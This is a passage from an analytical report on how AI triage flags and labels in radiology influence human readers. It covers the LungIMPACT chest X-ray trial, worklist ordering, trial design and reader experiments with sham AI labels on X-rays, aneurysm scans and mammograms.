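Readers' reports disagreed with the software about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total, so readers were certainly not just copying it. Experienced reviewers examined 26,505 of these X-rays and found something that needed action on 4,994 (about 19%), ranging from suspected lung cancer to minor findings for the family doctor. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, but this includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

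These 4,994 X-rays are not a count of readers' mistakes, because a reader could have correctly reported a possible tumour but disagreed with the software about the size of the heart. The reviewers went through the individual findings and judged 28,133 of the software's positive marks to be false. They also found 5,777 abnormalities that the software had missed. Readers told the trial team that they could dismiss most false marks quickly.

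Even with a 30% disagreement rate, the marks may still have influenced readers. Without the marks, the same readers might have disagreed with the software on 35% of the X-rays, for example. The marks would then have changed their minds, for better or worse, on the other 5%, and the data would show these cases as ordinary agreement. Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what readers would have found without AI.

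Interviews at the trial's hospitals suggest that readers sometimes agreed with the flag reluctantly. In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) found that radiographers tended to go along with an abnormal flag even when they suspected it was false. The researchers attribute this to accountability, because the radiographer remains responsible for the report if the software turns out to be right. This is closer to defensive medicine than to automation bias as usually defined, since these readers followed the flag despite doubting it. Because the finding comes from interviews, it doesn't show how often this happened, and it should be weighed against the thousands of marks that readers rejected.

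A systems designer told Stavropoulou and colleagues in an interview that one of the hospitals also added a column showing "yes" or "no" for an abnormality. An explicit "no" may be more reassuring than an ambiguous empty space.

### The 33 joint misses

LungIMPACT has one big advantage over the hemorrhage deployments. Its researchers followed patients to see who received a lung cancer diagnosis, so they could identify cancers that neither the software nor the reader had picked up. Of the 558 patients with cancer, 33 had an X-ray that both had called normal:

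| | Report abnormal | Report normal |
|---|---|---|
| Software result abnormal | 450 patients, median 38 days to diagnosis | 53 patients, 106 days |
| Software result normal | 22 patients, 50 days | 33 patients, 177 days |

At first sight, this looks like strong evidence of false reassurance. Readers called the X-ray normal in about 11% of patients when the software called it abnormal, and in 60% when the software called it normal. If readers and the software had made their errors independently, there would have been between eight and nine joint misses instead of 33.

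But the reader and the software can both miss hard cases, and neither is at fault when a tumour does not show up on the X-ray. X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers, according to *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a statement from UCLH, the London hospital trust that led the study.

A made-up example shows how much shared difficulty could explain. Suppose that 60 of the 558 cancers were faint or invisible, and that the software missed 70% of these and readers missed 75%, while on the other 498 the software missed 2.6% and readers 8%. Even if readers never saw the software's results, the software would miss about 55 cancers, readers would report about 85 as normal, and both would miss about 32. The trial's actual figures were 55, 86 and 33. Shared difficulty could therefore explain the whole pattern, although a mixture of shared difficulty and false reassurance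 would also fit the numbers.

The 177-day median wait shows that a long delay often followed a normal report from both sources, which matters a great deal to the patient. But it doesn't settle the question either, because some of that delay might have occurred however carefully anyone had read the X-ray. A tumour too small to see may take months to cause symptoms that prompt another test.

The table can also leave out errors. Woznitza and colleagues counted an X-ray as abnormal if the report or the software mentioned any abnormality, whether or not it was the cancer. If both the report and the software mentioned an enlarged heart but missed the tumour, the patient would be among the 450.

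For 53 patients, the software result was abnormal but the reader, who had access to the software's marks, reported no abnormality. This is the opposite of false reassurance, in which a normal software result leads a reader to miss an abnormality. Arjun Nair, a radiologist on the trial, told UCLH that these cases interested the team most. Some may be errors caused by distrust, since a reader who has dismissed many false marks may dismiss a correct one too. However, Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by readers and planned a closer study.

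### What the order of the list gives away

Even when the label is hidden, as it was at Geisinger, radiologists can infer the software's result from a scan's place in the queue. HealthExec quotes Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, making this point in an article in *Academic Radiology*. He thought this might lead radiologists to see abnormalities that do not exist or to hedge in their reports.

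How much a radiologist can infer from a scan's position in the list depends on what else can move a scan. Suppose a radiologist sees 20 outpatient scans marked "stat", of which the software upgraded five and doctors marked the other 15. If half of the upgraded scans contain a bleed and 10% of the others do, the radiologist should expect a bleed in 20% of the group. If doctors marked only one scan and the software upgraded five, the figure rises to 43%. If only the software can send an outpatient scan to the top, the radiologist can learn as much from its position as from a coloured mark. The same is true if the radiologist sees the scan suddenly jump up the list.

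Geisinger's radiologists did not know about the process, so they had no reason to make this inference. But they could see the word "stat", which normally meant that the patient came from the emergency department or that the ordering doctor considered the scan urgent. One upgraded scan belonged to an 88-year-old woman on a blood thinner who had been confused for a week. Her doctor had ordered a routine scan, but the radiologist received it as urgent and reported a bleed. Radiologists may have searched such scans more carefully because they believed another doctor was worried, so the software could affect their reading without their knowing it was involved.

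Reordering can also change readings by grouping abnormal scans together. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this concern about mammography, where triage can give a radiologist a list with an unusually high share of cancers. The radiologist may then unconsciously change how much evidence they need to call a scan abnormal. At Geisinger, 64% of upgraded scans had a reported bleed, versus 10% of those left as routine. After several bleeds in a row, a faint streak may look more suspicious.

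### What a trial of visible flags would need

Researchers at Stanford University planned a trial that would have dealt with part of this problem. According to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2022), each radiologist would have read chest X-rays in three orders: by the hospital's usual rules, by the software's confidence that an X-ray was abnormal, and at random. Radiologists would not have known whether a list was random or sorted by software, so an X-ray's place at the top might have meant nothing. After opening several abnormal X-rays in a row, though, a radiologist could still have guessed that the software had sorted the list.

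The trial never enrolled anyone. *Clinical Validation of Machine Learning Triage of Chest Radiographs*, another copy of the entry, gives the reason as "Change in research plan". The trial's main outcome was turnaround time, so even if completed, it would have shown more about speed than about how a flag affects interpretation.

To isolate the effect of displaying the flags, researchers would have to keep the reading order the same and randomise whether radiologists saw them. If scans were read in order of arrival, the trial would measure the effect of knowing the software's result, because radiologists who didn't see the flags couldn't infer them from the list. If the software set the order, those radiologists could infer some of the flags, so the trial would measure only what an explicit label adds to list position. That is a narrower question, but perhaps closer to the choice a hospital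 faces.

Randomising individual scans would change what a missing flag means. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, with 100 bleeds and 180 flags, a scan without a flag has a 1.2% chance of containing a bleed. If the researchers hid half of the flags at random, that chance would rise to 6%. Radiologists who knew about the arrangement would be right to find an unflagged scan less reassuring, which would weaken the effect the trial was meant to measure. Randomising whole days or shifts avoids this, and LungIMPACT showed that hospitals can do it on a large scale.

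Radiologists should not be able to choose their own group after seeing a result. In a German breast screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some readers chose their viewing software partly according to the AI's tag in the worklist. Comparing different shifts is also risky. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes an emergency department where residents saw the AI's hemorrhage results during the day and evening but not when they wrote preliminary reports at night. The night reports are useful as unaided readings, but fatigue and lower staffing could also explain why they differ from reports written on other shifts.

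A placebo could reduce some of the effects of knowing that AI is present. In the protocol for a trial of brain aneurysm software, *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, the control group receives output from a sham AI, and radiologists do not know which version they have. This is a strong test of whether accurate output helps, but it would not replace a group with no visible output, because sham flags can influence readers too.

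When the software reorders the list in both groups, researchers should also check how well they have hidden the flags. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists were asked whether the diagnostic material they received came from software or junior colleagues. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in the rest. Bang's blinding index subtracts the share of wrong guesses from the share of right ones within each group, so a score near zero means people could not tell. Radiologists in a trial of hidden flags could likewise guess, after each report, whether the software had flagged the scan.

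Someone who has seen neither the flag nor the original report has to determine the correct answer for each scan. At Geisinger, the neuroradiologist who re-read the scans could consult the patient's earlier and later scans, which can help show whether a faint streak was blood. A new trial would need to check unflagged scans the same way too, or follow patients long enough for missed findings to emerge.

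The hardest problem is the number of scans a trial would need. Suppose that radiologists reading unaided miss 5% of the bleeds that the software misses, and that seeing no flag raises this to 10%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 435 AI misses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten AI misses per 1,000 scans, that is about 87,000 scans in total, nearly as many as LungIMPACT had, and randomising by day would increase the number further. AI misses are even rarer for cancer. LungIMPACT's 93,326 X-rays included only 55 cancers for which the software result was normal. If the researchers had hidden the marks on half of the days, the smallest difference they could have reliably detected in how often readers missed those cancers would have been nearly 40 percentage points. Reader studies need far fewer scans because researchers can choose ones that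 the software gets wrong, or make up the errors themselves.

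## An experiment with false normal and abnormal labels on chest X-rays

Researchers can most easily get enough AI errors to study by inventing them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did this with chest X-rays. Their radiologists saw the word "Abnormal" or "Normal" in the corner of each image and believed an AI program had put it there. This label resembles a triage flag more than most experimental displays do, because it gives the reader little beyond a conclusion.

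### The sham software

Six radiologists with one to 14 years of experience read the same 90 X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions and nearly four months on average. Half of the X-rays showed a biopsy-confirmed lung cancer. The other half came from patients whose CT scan, taken within two weeks of the X-ray, showed no nodule or mass. For each X-ray, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Not recommending one for a patient with cancer counted as a miss, and recommending one for a patient without cancer counted as a false positive.

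The first session had no AI. Before each of the other three, the researchers told the radiologists that they would be testing a new program with an area under the ROC curve above 0.85, a standard measure of how well a test separates sick from healthy patients (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In fact Atalay, a chest radiologist, had chosen every label, and the labels were the same in all three sessions. They were right on 78 X-rays. Eight X-rays without cancer were labeled "Abnormal", and four with cancer were labeled "Normal". This gave the labels a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 82%, close to those of real products. An experimenter who did not know the right answers also read each label aloud.

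In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that they would keep the label in the patient's file, and in another that they would delete it. In the last session, they again said they would keep it, and they also drew a box around the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal.

One radiologist suspected that the experimenter was really studying the readers, so the analysis covers the other five. All six are among the paper's authors, but they did not know the experiment's purpose when they took part.

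### Errors on the mislabelled X-rays

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Session | Misses on the four cancers labelled "Normal" | False calls on the eight clean X-rays labelled "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (no labels shown) | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| Label kept on record | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
| Label deleted | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
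| Label kept, with a box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Without AI, the radiologists caught nearly all of the four cancers. With a false "Normal" label in the corner, they missed between a fifth and a third of them. False calls also rose by about 30 percentage points, from a rate that was already high. The paper's abstract describes all these increases as statistically significant, but the rise in false calls in the box session just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052).

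On the X-rays with correct labels, the radiologists were more accurate in every AI session than they had been alone. But the experiment also shows that a wrong label can make radiologists miss cancers they would otherwise have found, and the FDA clears AI triage tools on the premise that this will not happen. The experiment doesn't show that the radiologists gave the labels more weight than they deserved. A "Normal" label was right 37 times out of 41, so it was sensible to give it some weight.

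The miss rates come from only 20 readings per session, with five radiologists each reading four X-rays. The rates are estimates from a statistical model and don't convert exactly into counts, but they correspond to perhaps one miss without AI and six or seven with the kept label. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, a single X-ray on which all five radiologists changed their minds would produce a miss rate of 25%. The result is decent evidence that false reassurance happens, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

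The share of cancers was also unrealistically high. The radiologists knew that the set contained more disease than usual, but not how much more, which may partly explain why they made false calls on half of the eight clean X-rays before seeing any label. In a hospital, where most scans are clean, a missing flag matches what the reader already expects, so it might reassure more easily. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran psychology experiments with computer prompts on mammograms and still saw over-reliance when they made the cancers rarer.

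### What the order of the sessions can explain

The session without AI always came first and the box session always came last. Only the order of the two middle sessions varied, with three radiologists doing the kept-label session before the deleted-label session and two doing the reverse. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) criticises earlier chest X-ray studies for using a fixed order like this, because reading order or memory can bias the comparison. It used a randomised crossover instead.

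This objection is fairly weak for the main result. Practice and memory should make readers better at finding the same four tumours, which would hide the effect of false reassurance. Boredom could make readers worse, but they improved on the correctly labelled X-rays in the same sessions. The radiologists also can't simply have become more reluctant to order CT scans, because that would have reduced false calls, which rose along with misses. It is hard to think of an effect of time alone that would follow the labels so closely.

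The comparison between the box and the bare label is much less reliable. Misses fell from 33.0% with the label alone to 20.7% with the box, a difference of two or three readings out of 20, but the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time when the boxes were shown. They might have recognised a tumour, or become more sceptical of AI after two sessions with it. No group saw the boxes earlier, so the experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of the box.

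US triage software is not allowed to mark a location in the original image, so the two sessions that showed only a label, with miss rates of 27% to 33%, are closer to US practice. The order problem does little to weaken that inference. It does more to weaken the box comparison, which therefore does not justify concluding that the US ban on marks makes triage flags more dangerous.

The experiment also differs from most triage software, which leaves an unflagged scan blank. A blank probably reassures a radiologist less than an explicit "normal" read out by a person. The experiment is closer to the setup at the LungIMPACT hospital that added a "yes" or "no" column to its worklist.

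### Boxes, heatmaps and kept records

It is not obvious why boxes would prevent false reassurance, because the four planted misses were labelled "Normal" and so had no box to point out the tumour. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save effort on the abnormal X-rays, which leaves the radiologist with more attention for those labelled normal. In a pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who saw boxes on chest X-rays found lesions sooner but took longer over the whole reading, partly because they looked at the lesions for longer. This complicates the suggestion, since the faster search did not save time overall.

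Alternatively, a box may let the radiologist check the software's work. A radiologist who sees several boxes drawn around nothing learns that the software makes mistakes, and may then take a "Normal" label less seriously. That would explain fewer misses even if the boxes saved no effort.

The best recent support for showing a location comes from a mammography experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one step on a scale of suspicion. When the recommendation came first, six radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). With heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI, they followed it in 32 of 180 (18%). These numbers are larger than Bernstein's, but the heatmap session always came last in both studies, so the second does little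 to correct for that weakness in the first.

Some evidence also supports plain text. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, 2023), ten participants reported 140 chest X-rays without AI or with one of three displays, and text output significantly improved their detection of lung nodules. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) add in the published abstract that users did not perform best with the displays they preferred. A hospital that chooses a display by asking its radiologists could therefore choose one that helps them less than another would.

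Session order is less likely to explain the effect of keeping a record, because Bernstein and colleagues varied the order of those two sessions. The rate of false calls was 86.0% when the radiologists thought the label would be kept and 80.5% when they thought it would be deleted (p = 0.03), a difference of about two readings out of 40. For misses, the difference was about one reading out of 20 and could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The researchers suggest that agreeing feels safer to a radiologist who might be sued, because a saved label leaves evidence of any disagreement. This worry is covered in the mock-jury studies described later.

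This explanation is plausible and fits the LungIMPACT interviews, in which radiographers went along with flags they doubted because they were accountable for the report. Nobody could be sued in the experiment, so the effect might be stronger in practice. However, the excluded radiologist had not noticed the difference between keeping and deleting. The effect is worth testing again with more readers before anyone bases a records policy on it.

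### Missing prompts on mammograms

Bernstein and colleagues cite one clear precedent, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), which studied an early program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers from British screening centres used it on 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The researchers chose cases so that the program failed on 20 of the cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking 11 only in the wrong place.

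The original plan had no control group. The readers then did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 others to read the same cases without the program:

| Cancers | Found with the program | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 21% | 46% |
| Marks in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Correct mark | 81% | 90% |

The first row is the result usually quoted, and it probably overstates the effect. Six experienced readers reviewed the cancers afterwards, and their comments led the researchers to reclassify six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers become 33% and 54%. In the last row, readers with the program did nine points worse even on correctly marked cancers, where it should have helped. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the group with the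 program may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting the nine points leaves a gap of 12 points on the unmarked cancers that were probably visible, and perhaps less, because correct marks may have hidden part of the difference between the groups.

Still, the questionnaires make false reassurance more plausible. All 20 readers had used the program in an earlier trial, in which it missed about a third of the cancers. This time it missed two thirds. Of the ten who answered, four thought it was missing the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones. At least some of these readers did not notice the increase in misses, which weakens a common objection to reader studies, that radiologists become wary of a tool that fails too often.

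Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which the absence of a mark could lead a reader to miss a tumour. The reader might search less carefully and never see it, or might see something ambiguous and decide it must be harmless because the program had not marked it. The difference matters for design, since a more thorough search would not help a reader who has already seen the tumour and dismissed it.

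Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to study this in *Automation bias in action*. Ten NHS breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the product missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This is the strongest of the recent results on AI misses because it comes from 140 readings in each round instead of 20, and the errors were the software's own.

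On those cancers the readers also moved their eyes slightly less, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers put less effort into the search and so failed to detect the tumours. That may be part of the explanation, but the difference is tiny. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without prompts, over which 0.03 fixations per second adds up to less than one fixation. Such a small difference seems unlikely to account for a drop of 32 points, so some readers probably saw the tumour but persuaded themselves it wasn't one.

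Part of the 32 points could come from readers becoming less willing to recall anyone in the second round, a weakness in the design that Bernstein's results avoid. Such a shift would produce more missed cancers and fewer false calls, and specificity on the falsely marked mammograms did rise from 21% to 39%. The eye tracking counts somewhat against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. According to Hall, the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the software was wrong.

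Similarly, *The message matters* cites several experiments in which people missed more cancers when a computer prompt failed than when they had no prompts at all. So it is a little odd that *MDEF-AI*, a paper about evaluating clinical software, describes reliance on a missing alert as "almost entirely overlooked". But it usefully predicts that the problem will grow as software becomes more accurate and clinicians trust it more.

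### How often readers follow a wrong result

A Korean experiment gives some support to that prediction. In *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023), 30 readers interpreted 120 chest X-rays, half of them with cancer. The researchers then divided the readers into two equally accurate groups. For the second reading, one group used a good AI model and the other used a deliberately weak one, trained on only 10% of the data. The readers did not know that there were two models.

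The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the good model and stayed at 0.75 with the weak one. Readers changed their original interpretation to follow the good model in 67% of cases (224 of 334) and the weak one in 59% (229 of 386). They were a little more cautious with the weak model, but still far less cautious than they should have been. Experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who read accurately with AI.

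An average can stay the same while some readings get worse and others improve. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) describes a 65-year-old man with a 3-centimetre cancer in the right lung. A radiologist with 17 years of experience marked it correctly in the first session. In the second session, the weak model classified the X-ray as normal, and the radiologist withdrew the mark. This looks like the second of Alberdi's explanations, since the radiologist had been able to see the tumour.

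Figures like these can overstate the AI's influence, because some readers would have made the same error alone. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, for example, readers followed the AI in 70% of its misses, but that figure includes any findings they would have missed without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports both how often pathologists agreed with the AI's errors and how often they would have been right alone. The AI was wrong in 120 assisted readings, and the pathologists agreed with it in 93 (78%). In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without AI. The AI had therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one 12 times, or in 10% of its errors.

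Readers can also resist the AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76, including 52 fractures the AI had missed. This count leaves out the fractures on which most readers deferred to the AI, so it can't be a rate of resistance. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* makes a fairer comparison. When the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person, so at least some doctors trust software less than they trust a colleague.

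Warnings might increase that resistance, but they need to be strong. In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, telling people about the drawbacks of computer prompts had no effect. In their second, a more forceful warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance. A sentence in a product's labelling seems closer to the warning in the first experiment.

### Planted misses and real ones

Bernstein and colleagues argue that false reassurance is probably greater in hospitals than in their experiment, partly because they planted errors on X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly. On a harder X-ray, a radiologist has less evidence of their own to set against the label, so the label may well be more persuasive. But this argument overlooks that radiologists already miss more on harder X-rays, which limits how many more findings a false normal label can make them miss. If a radiologist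 reading alone would find only 10% of a group of faint tumours, the label can make them miss at most another 10 in every 100.

Real software tends to fail on such tumours. The weak model in the Korean study was right on 95% of the easy X-rays, 45% of the intermediate ones and 28% of the difficult ones. In *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection*, by Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), nine radiologists and nine general physicians looked for cancer on 312 chest X-rays, and the software flagged 39 of the 59 cancers. Before seeing its output, the readers had found about 69% of the cancers it flagged but only 10% of those it missed.

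Software misses in Ueda's study therefore had little in common with Bernstein's planted ones, which radiologists found 97% of the time when reading alone. One way to compare the experiments is to ask what share of the readers' own detections disappeared once they saw the software's output:

| Study | Found unaided | Found with the software's output | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, label kept | 97% | 67% | 31% |
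| Alberdi and colleagues, no mark | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Taib and colleagues | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 10% | 10% | 3% |

In the first three, readers lost between a third and a half of what they would have found, while in Ueda's they lost one detection out of 37. The display could explain the difference, because Ueda's readers recorded their own opinion before they saw the output, whereas most triage flags arrive first. They also revised that opinion in the same sitting, so the losses could not include the ordinary inconsistency between readings months apart. But the Milan experiment is a reason not to rely on a read-first display. When its radiologists saw the wrong recommendation after a first reading, they still moved towards it in 34% of cases, almost as often as when they saw it beforehand, although moving one step along a scale is easier than deleting a tumour.

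Triage software can also leave an obvious finding unflagged for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to see. At one hospital in the FDA-funded stroke study, the software returned no result for 11% of scans. If the radiologist takes a missing result for a negative one, the mistake is as likely to affect a large, easily visible blockage as a faint one. The false normal labels in Bernstein's experiment are a good model of this situation.

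### The break-even rule

The earlier formula for stroke software counted only the extra misses on unflagged scans, but a flag can also prevent misses. Suppose the software misses a share *m* of findings. On those unflagged findings, the readers' miss rate rises by *a* compared with unaided reading. On the flagged ones, it falls by *b*. The flag improves detection only if it prevents more misses than it causes, which means (1 − *m*)*b* > *ma*. Dividing by (1 − *m*) gives the smallest improvement that will do:

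*b* > *a* × *m* / (1 − *m*)

If the software misses 10% of findings and readers miss those findings 30 percentage points more often, as in Bernstein's experiment with the kept label, *b* has to exceed 3.3 points. The table gives the threshold for other values. The 40% row corresponds to the stroke software when researchers counted all the proximal arteries they assessed.

| Findings the software misses | *a* = 5 points | *a* = 15 points | *a* = 30 points |
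|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 10 | 20 |

These thresholds are mostly low, which helps to explain how AI can seriously worsen radiologists' reading of the cases it misses and still improve their results overall. In Ueda's study, the readers gained 117 detections on flagged cancers and lost one on unflagged cancers, and their sensitivity rose from 49% to 60%. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* points out that the journal *Radiology* published a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate a week after it published Taib's results. Both findings can be true of the same product.

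The rule is much harder to satisfy when the readers are already very good. Suppose that unaided radiologists miss only 1.4% of brain hemorrhages, a figure from a study in Alabama described later. They would miss 14 of every 1,000 bleeds, so even perfect use of the flags could prevent at most 14 misses. If all 14 were among the 900 flagged bleeds, *b* could reach about 1.6 points, less than half of the 3.3 needed. False reassurance of 30 points would add 30 misses among the 100 unflagged bleeds, raising the overall miss rate from 1.4% to at least 3%.

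For these readers, the break-even value of *a* is at most 14 points. The true value is probably lower, because software often misses the same bleeds that radiologists miss. If seven of the 14 missed bleeds were unflagged, flags could help radiologists catch only the other seven, and a rise of seven points on the unflagged bleeds would cancel that benefit.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* gives some reason to doubt that *a* is as high as 30 points for hemorrhage. In that study, software missed 45 bleeds, about 4% of the total, while radiologists who could see its results missed 12. If all 12 were among the 45, radiologists missed 27% of the unflagged bleeds, which is the most they could have missed, and they would presumably have missed a few of those without the software. The rise may have been much smaller, or zero.

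Miss rates can also be higher than 1.4% in some settings. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 examinations from an emergency radiology department, with 176 confirmed bleeds. At least one of the three algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first reader had missed, nearly 14% of the total. When the first reader misses that many, a flag could cause considerable false reassurance and still reduce the number of missed bleeds. However, a second radiologist found 16 of the 24, so a hospital that already has two people read each scan would gain far less.

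The rule counts missed findings but not false reports, even though false flags are far more common than AI misses. In the earlier example with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the AI raised nine false flags for every bleed it missed at 10% prevalence, and 49 at 2%.

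## False alarms on brain aneurysm scans and mammograms

A radiologist who believes a false flag may send a healthy patient for another scan or an invasive test. This is a particular risk with brain aneurysms, because few people have one and software raises many false alarms. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence at 2% and take a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% from an earlier review. Of every 1,000 scans, such software would flag 18 with an aneurysm and 162 without, so about one flag in ten would be correct. (The paper gives one in nine, but that is the ratio of true flags to false ones.)

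### Twenty aneurysm scans

The 20 scans in the Munich experiment were MR angiograms (MRI scans of the arteries) from an outpatient practice that routinely used the software, mdbrain. Ten scans had at least one false mark, and the other ten had only correct ones. The false marks were on normal structures that resemble aneurysms, such as a loop in an artery or the funnel-shaped start of a small branch. Two senior neuroradiologists agreed on the correct answer for every scan, although only one patient had undergone a catheter angiogram, the most reliable test.

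Three of the nine readers were residents with six to twelve months of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. In the first session they read half of the scans with the software and half without, and in the second they swapped the halves. Practice and memory should therefore have affected both conditions about equally, which makes the design stronger than Bernstein's, which used a fixed order.

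Two features of the study design encouraged readers to trust the software. Before starting, they saw five sample cases in which its marks were all correct. They also had to look at the marks before the original images, just as a radiologist sees a triage flag before opening the scan.

Readers rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The first three rows below cover the false marks, with 30 ratings per group, and the rest of the rows cover all the scans.

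| Without software → with software | Residents | Radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly no aneurysm" | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Recommended a follow-up MRI | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Recommended a catheter angiogram | 1 → 1 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Sensitivity per aneurysm | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity per patient | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |
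| Mean reading time in seconds | 228 → 164 | 157 → 126 | 154 → 118 |

The false marks lowered the residents' specificity by 15 percentage points, equivalent to four or five more scans wrongly called positive, and led them to recommend 12 more MRIs. Most of the extra MRIs were therefore probably for marks that the residents still thought unlikely to be aneurysms. A study that counted only wrong diagnoses would miss many of these extra MRIs.

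The software also helped the residents find every aneurysm. If their results carried over to 1,000 ordinary scans, the 162 false flags would lead to about 65 extra MRIs, and the 18 correct flags would reveal five or six aneurysms that the residents would otherwise have missed. That is roughly 11 extra MRIs for each extra aneurysm found, before a senior radiologist checks the residents' work. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on which aneurysms need treatment, and several readers complained that they had no standard guidelines for managing aneurysms.

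All three groups read faster with the software, by 43 seconds per scan on average. Many readers trusted that its makers had tuned it to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have missed. The experiment did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, so it cannot show whether readers saved time by searching less carefully.

### What 30 ratings can establish

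Each group's 30 ratings came from three people looking at the same ten scans, so the ratings are not independent. Chance variation between readings is unlikely to explain the change in the residents' ratings (p = 0.002). The false marks probably misled these three residents, but other residents might respond differently.

The neuroradiologists' result is weaker than it looks. If eight of their 30 ratings had changed, four in each direction, the total would still be 19, but the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 18 percentage points to a rise of the same size, even if the ratings were independent. One of the three neuroradiologists had also matched the reference diagnosis on every scan without the software, which may not be typical.

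The sample was also smaller than it appears in the paper. Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed 208 readings, and they had 360. But for the paired test they used, the calculation gives the number of pairs needed. They had 180 pairs, only 90 of which concerned false marks. A non-significant result in one group of 30 pairs does not show that false marks have no effect on experienced readers.

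Experienced readers might also behave differently at work. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive result even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk, which they didn't face when reading these 20 scans.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Experience gave less protection in an experiment on mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. BI-RADS is a standard scale on which higher numbers mean greater suspicion of cancer. A sham AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

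Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These are not before-and-after figures, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. Part of the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers must come from right suggestions improving their answers. A simple model can separate the two effects. Suppose that a reader adopts a share *d* of the suggestions without question and otherwise makes an independent judgement, which is correct with probability *p*:

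accuracy with right suggestions = *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*

accuracy with wrong suggestions = (1 − *d*)*p*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *d*, and *p* then follows from the second line.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with right suggestions | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct with wrong suggestions | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
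| Estimated share of suggestions adopted (*d*) | 60% | 57% | 37% |
| Estimated accuracy alone (*p*) | 49% | 57% | 72% |
| Estimated loss from wrong suggestions | 30 points | 32 points | 26 points |

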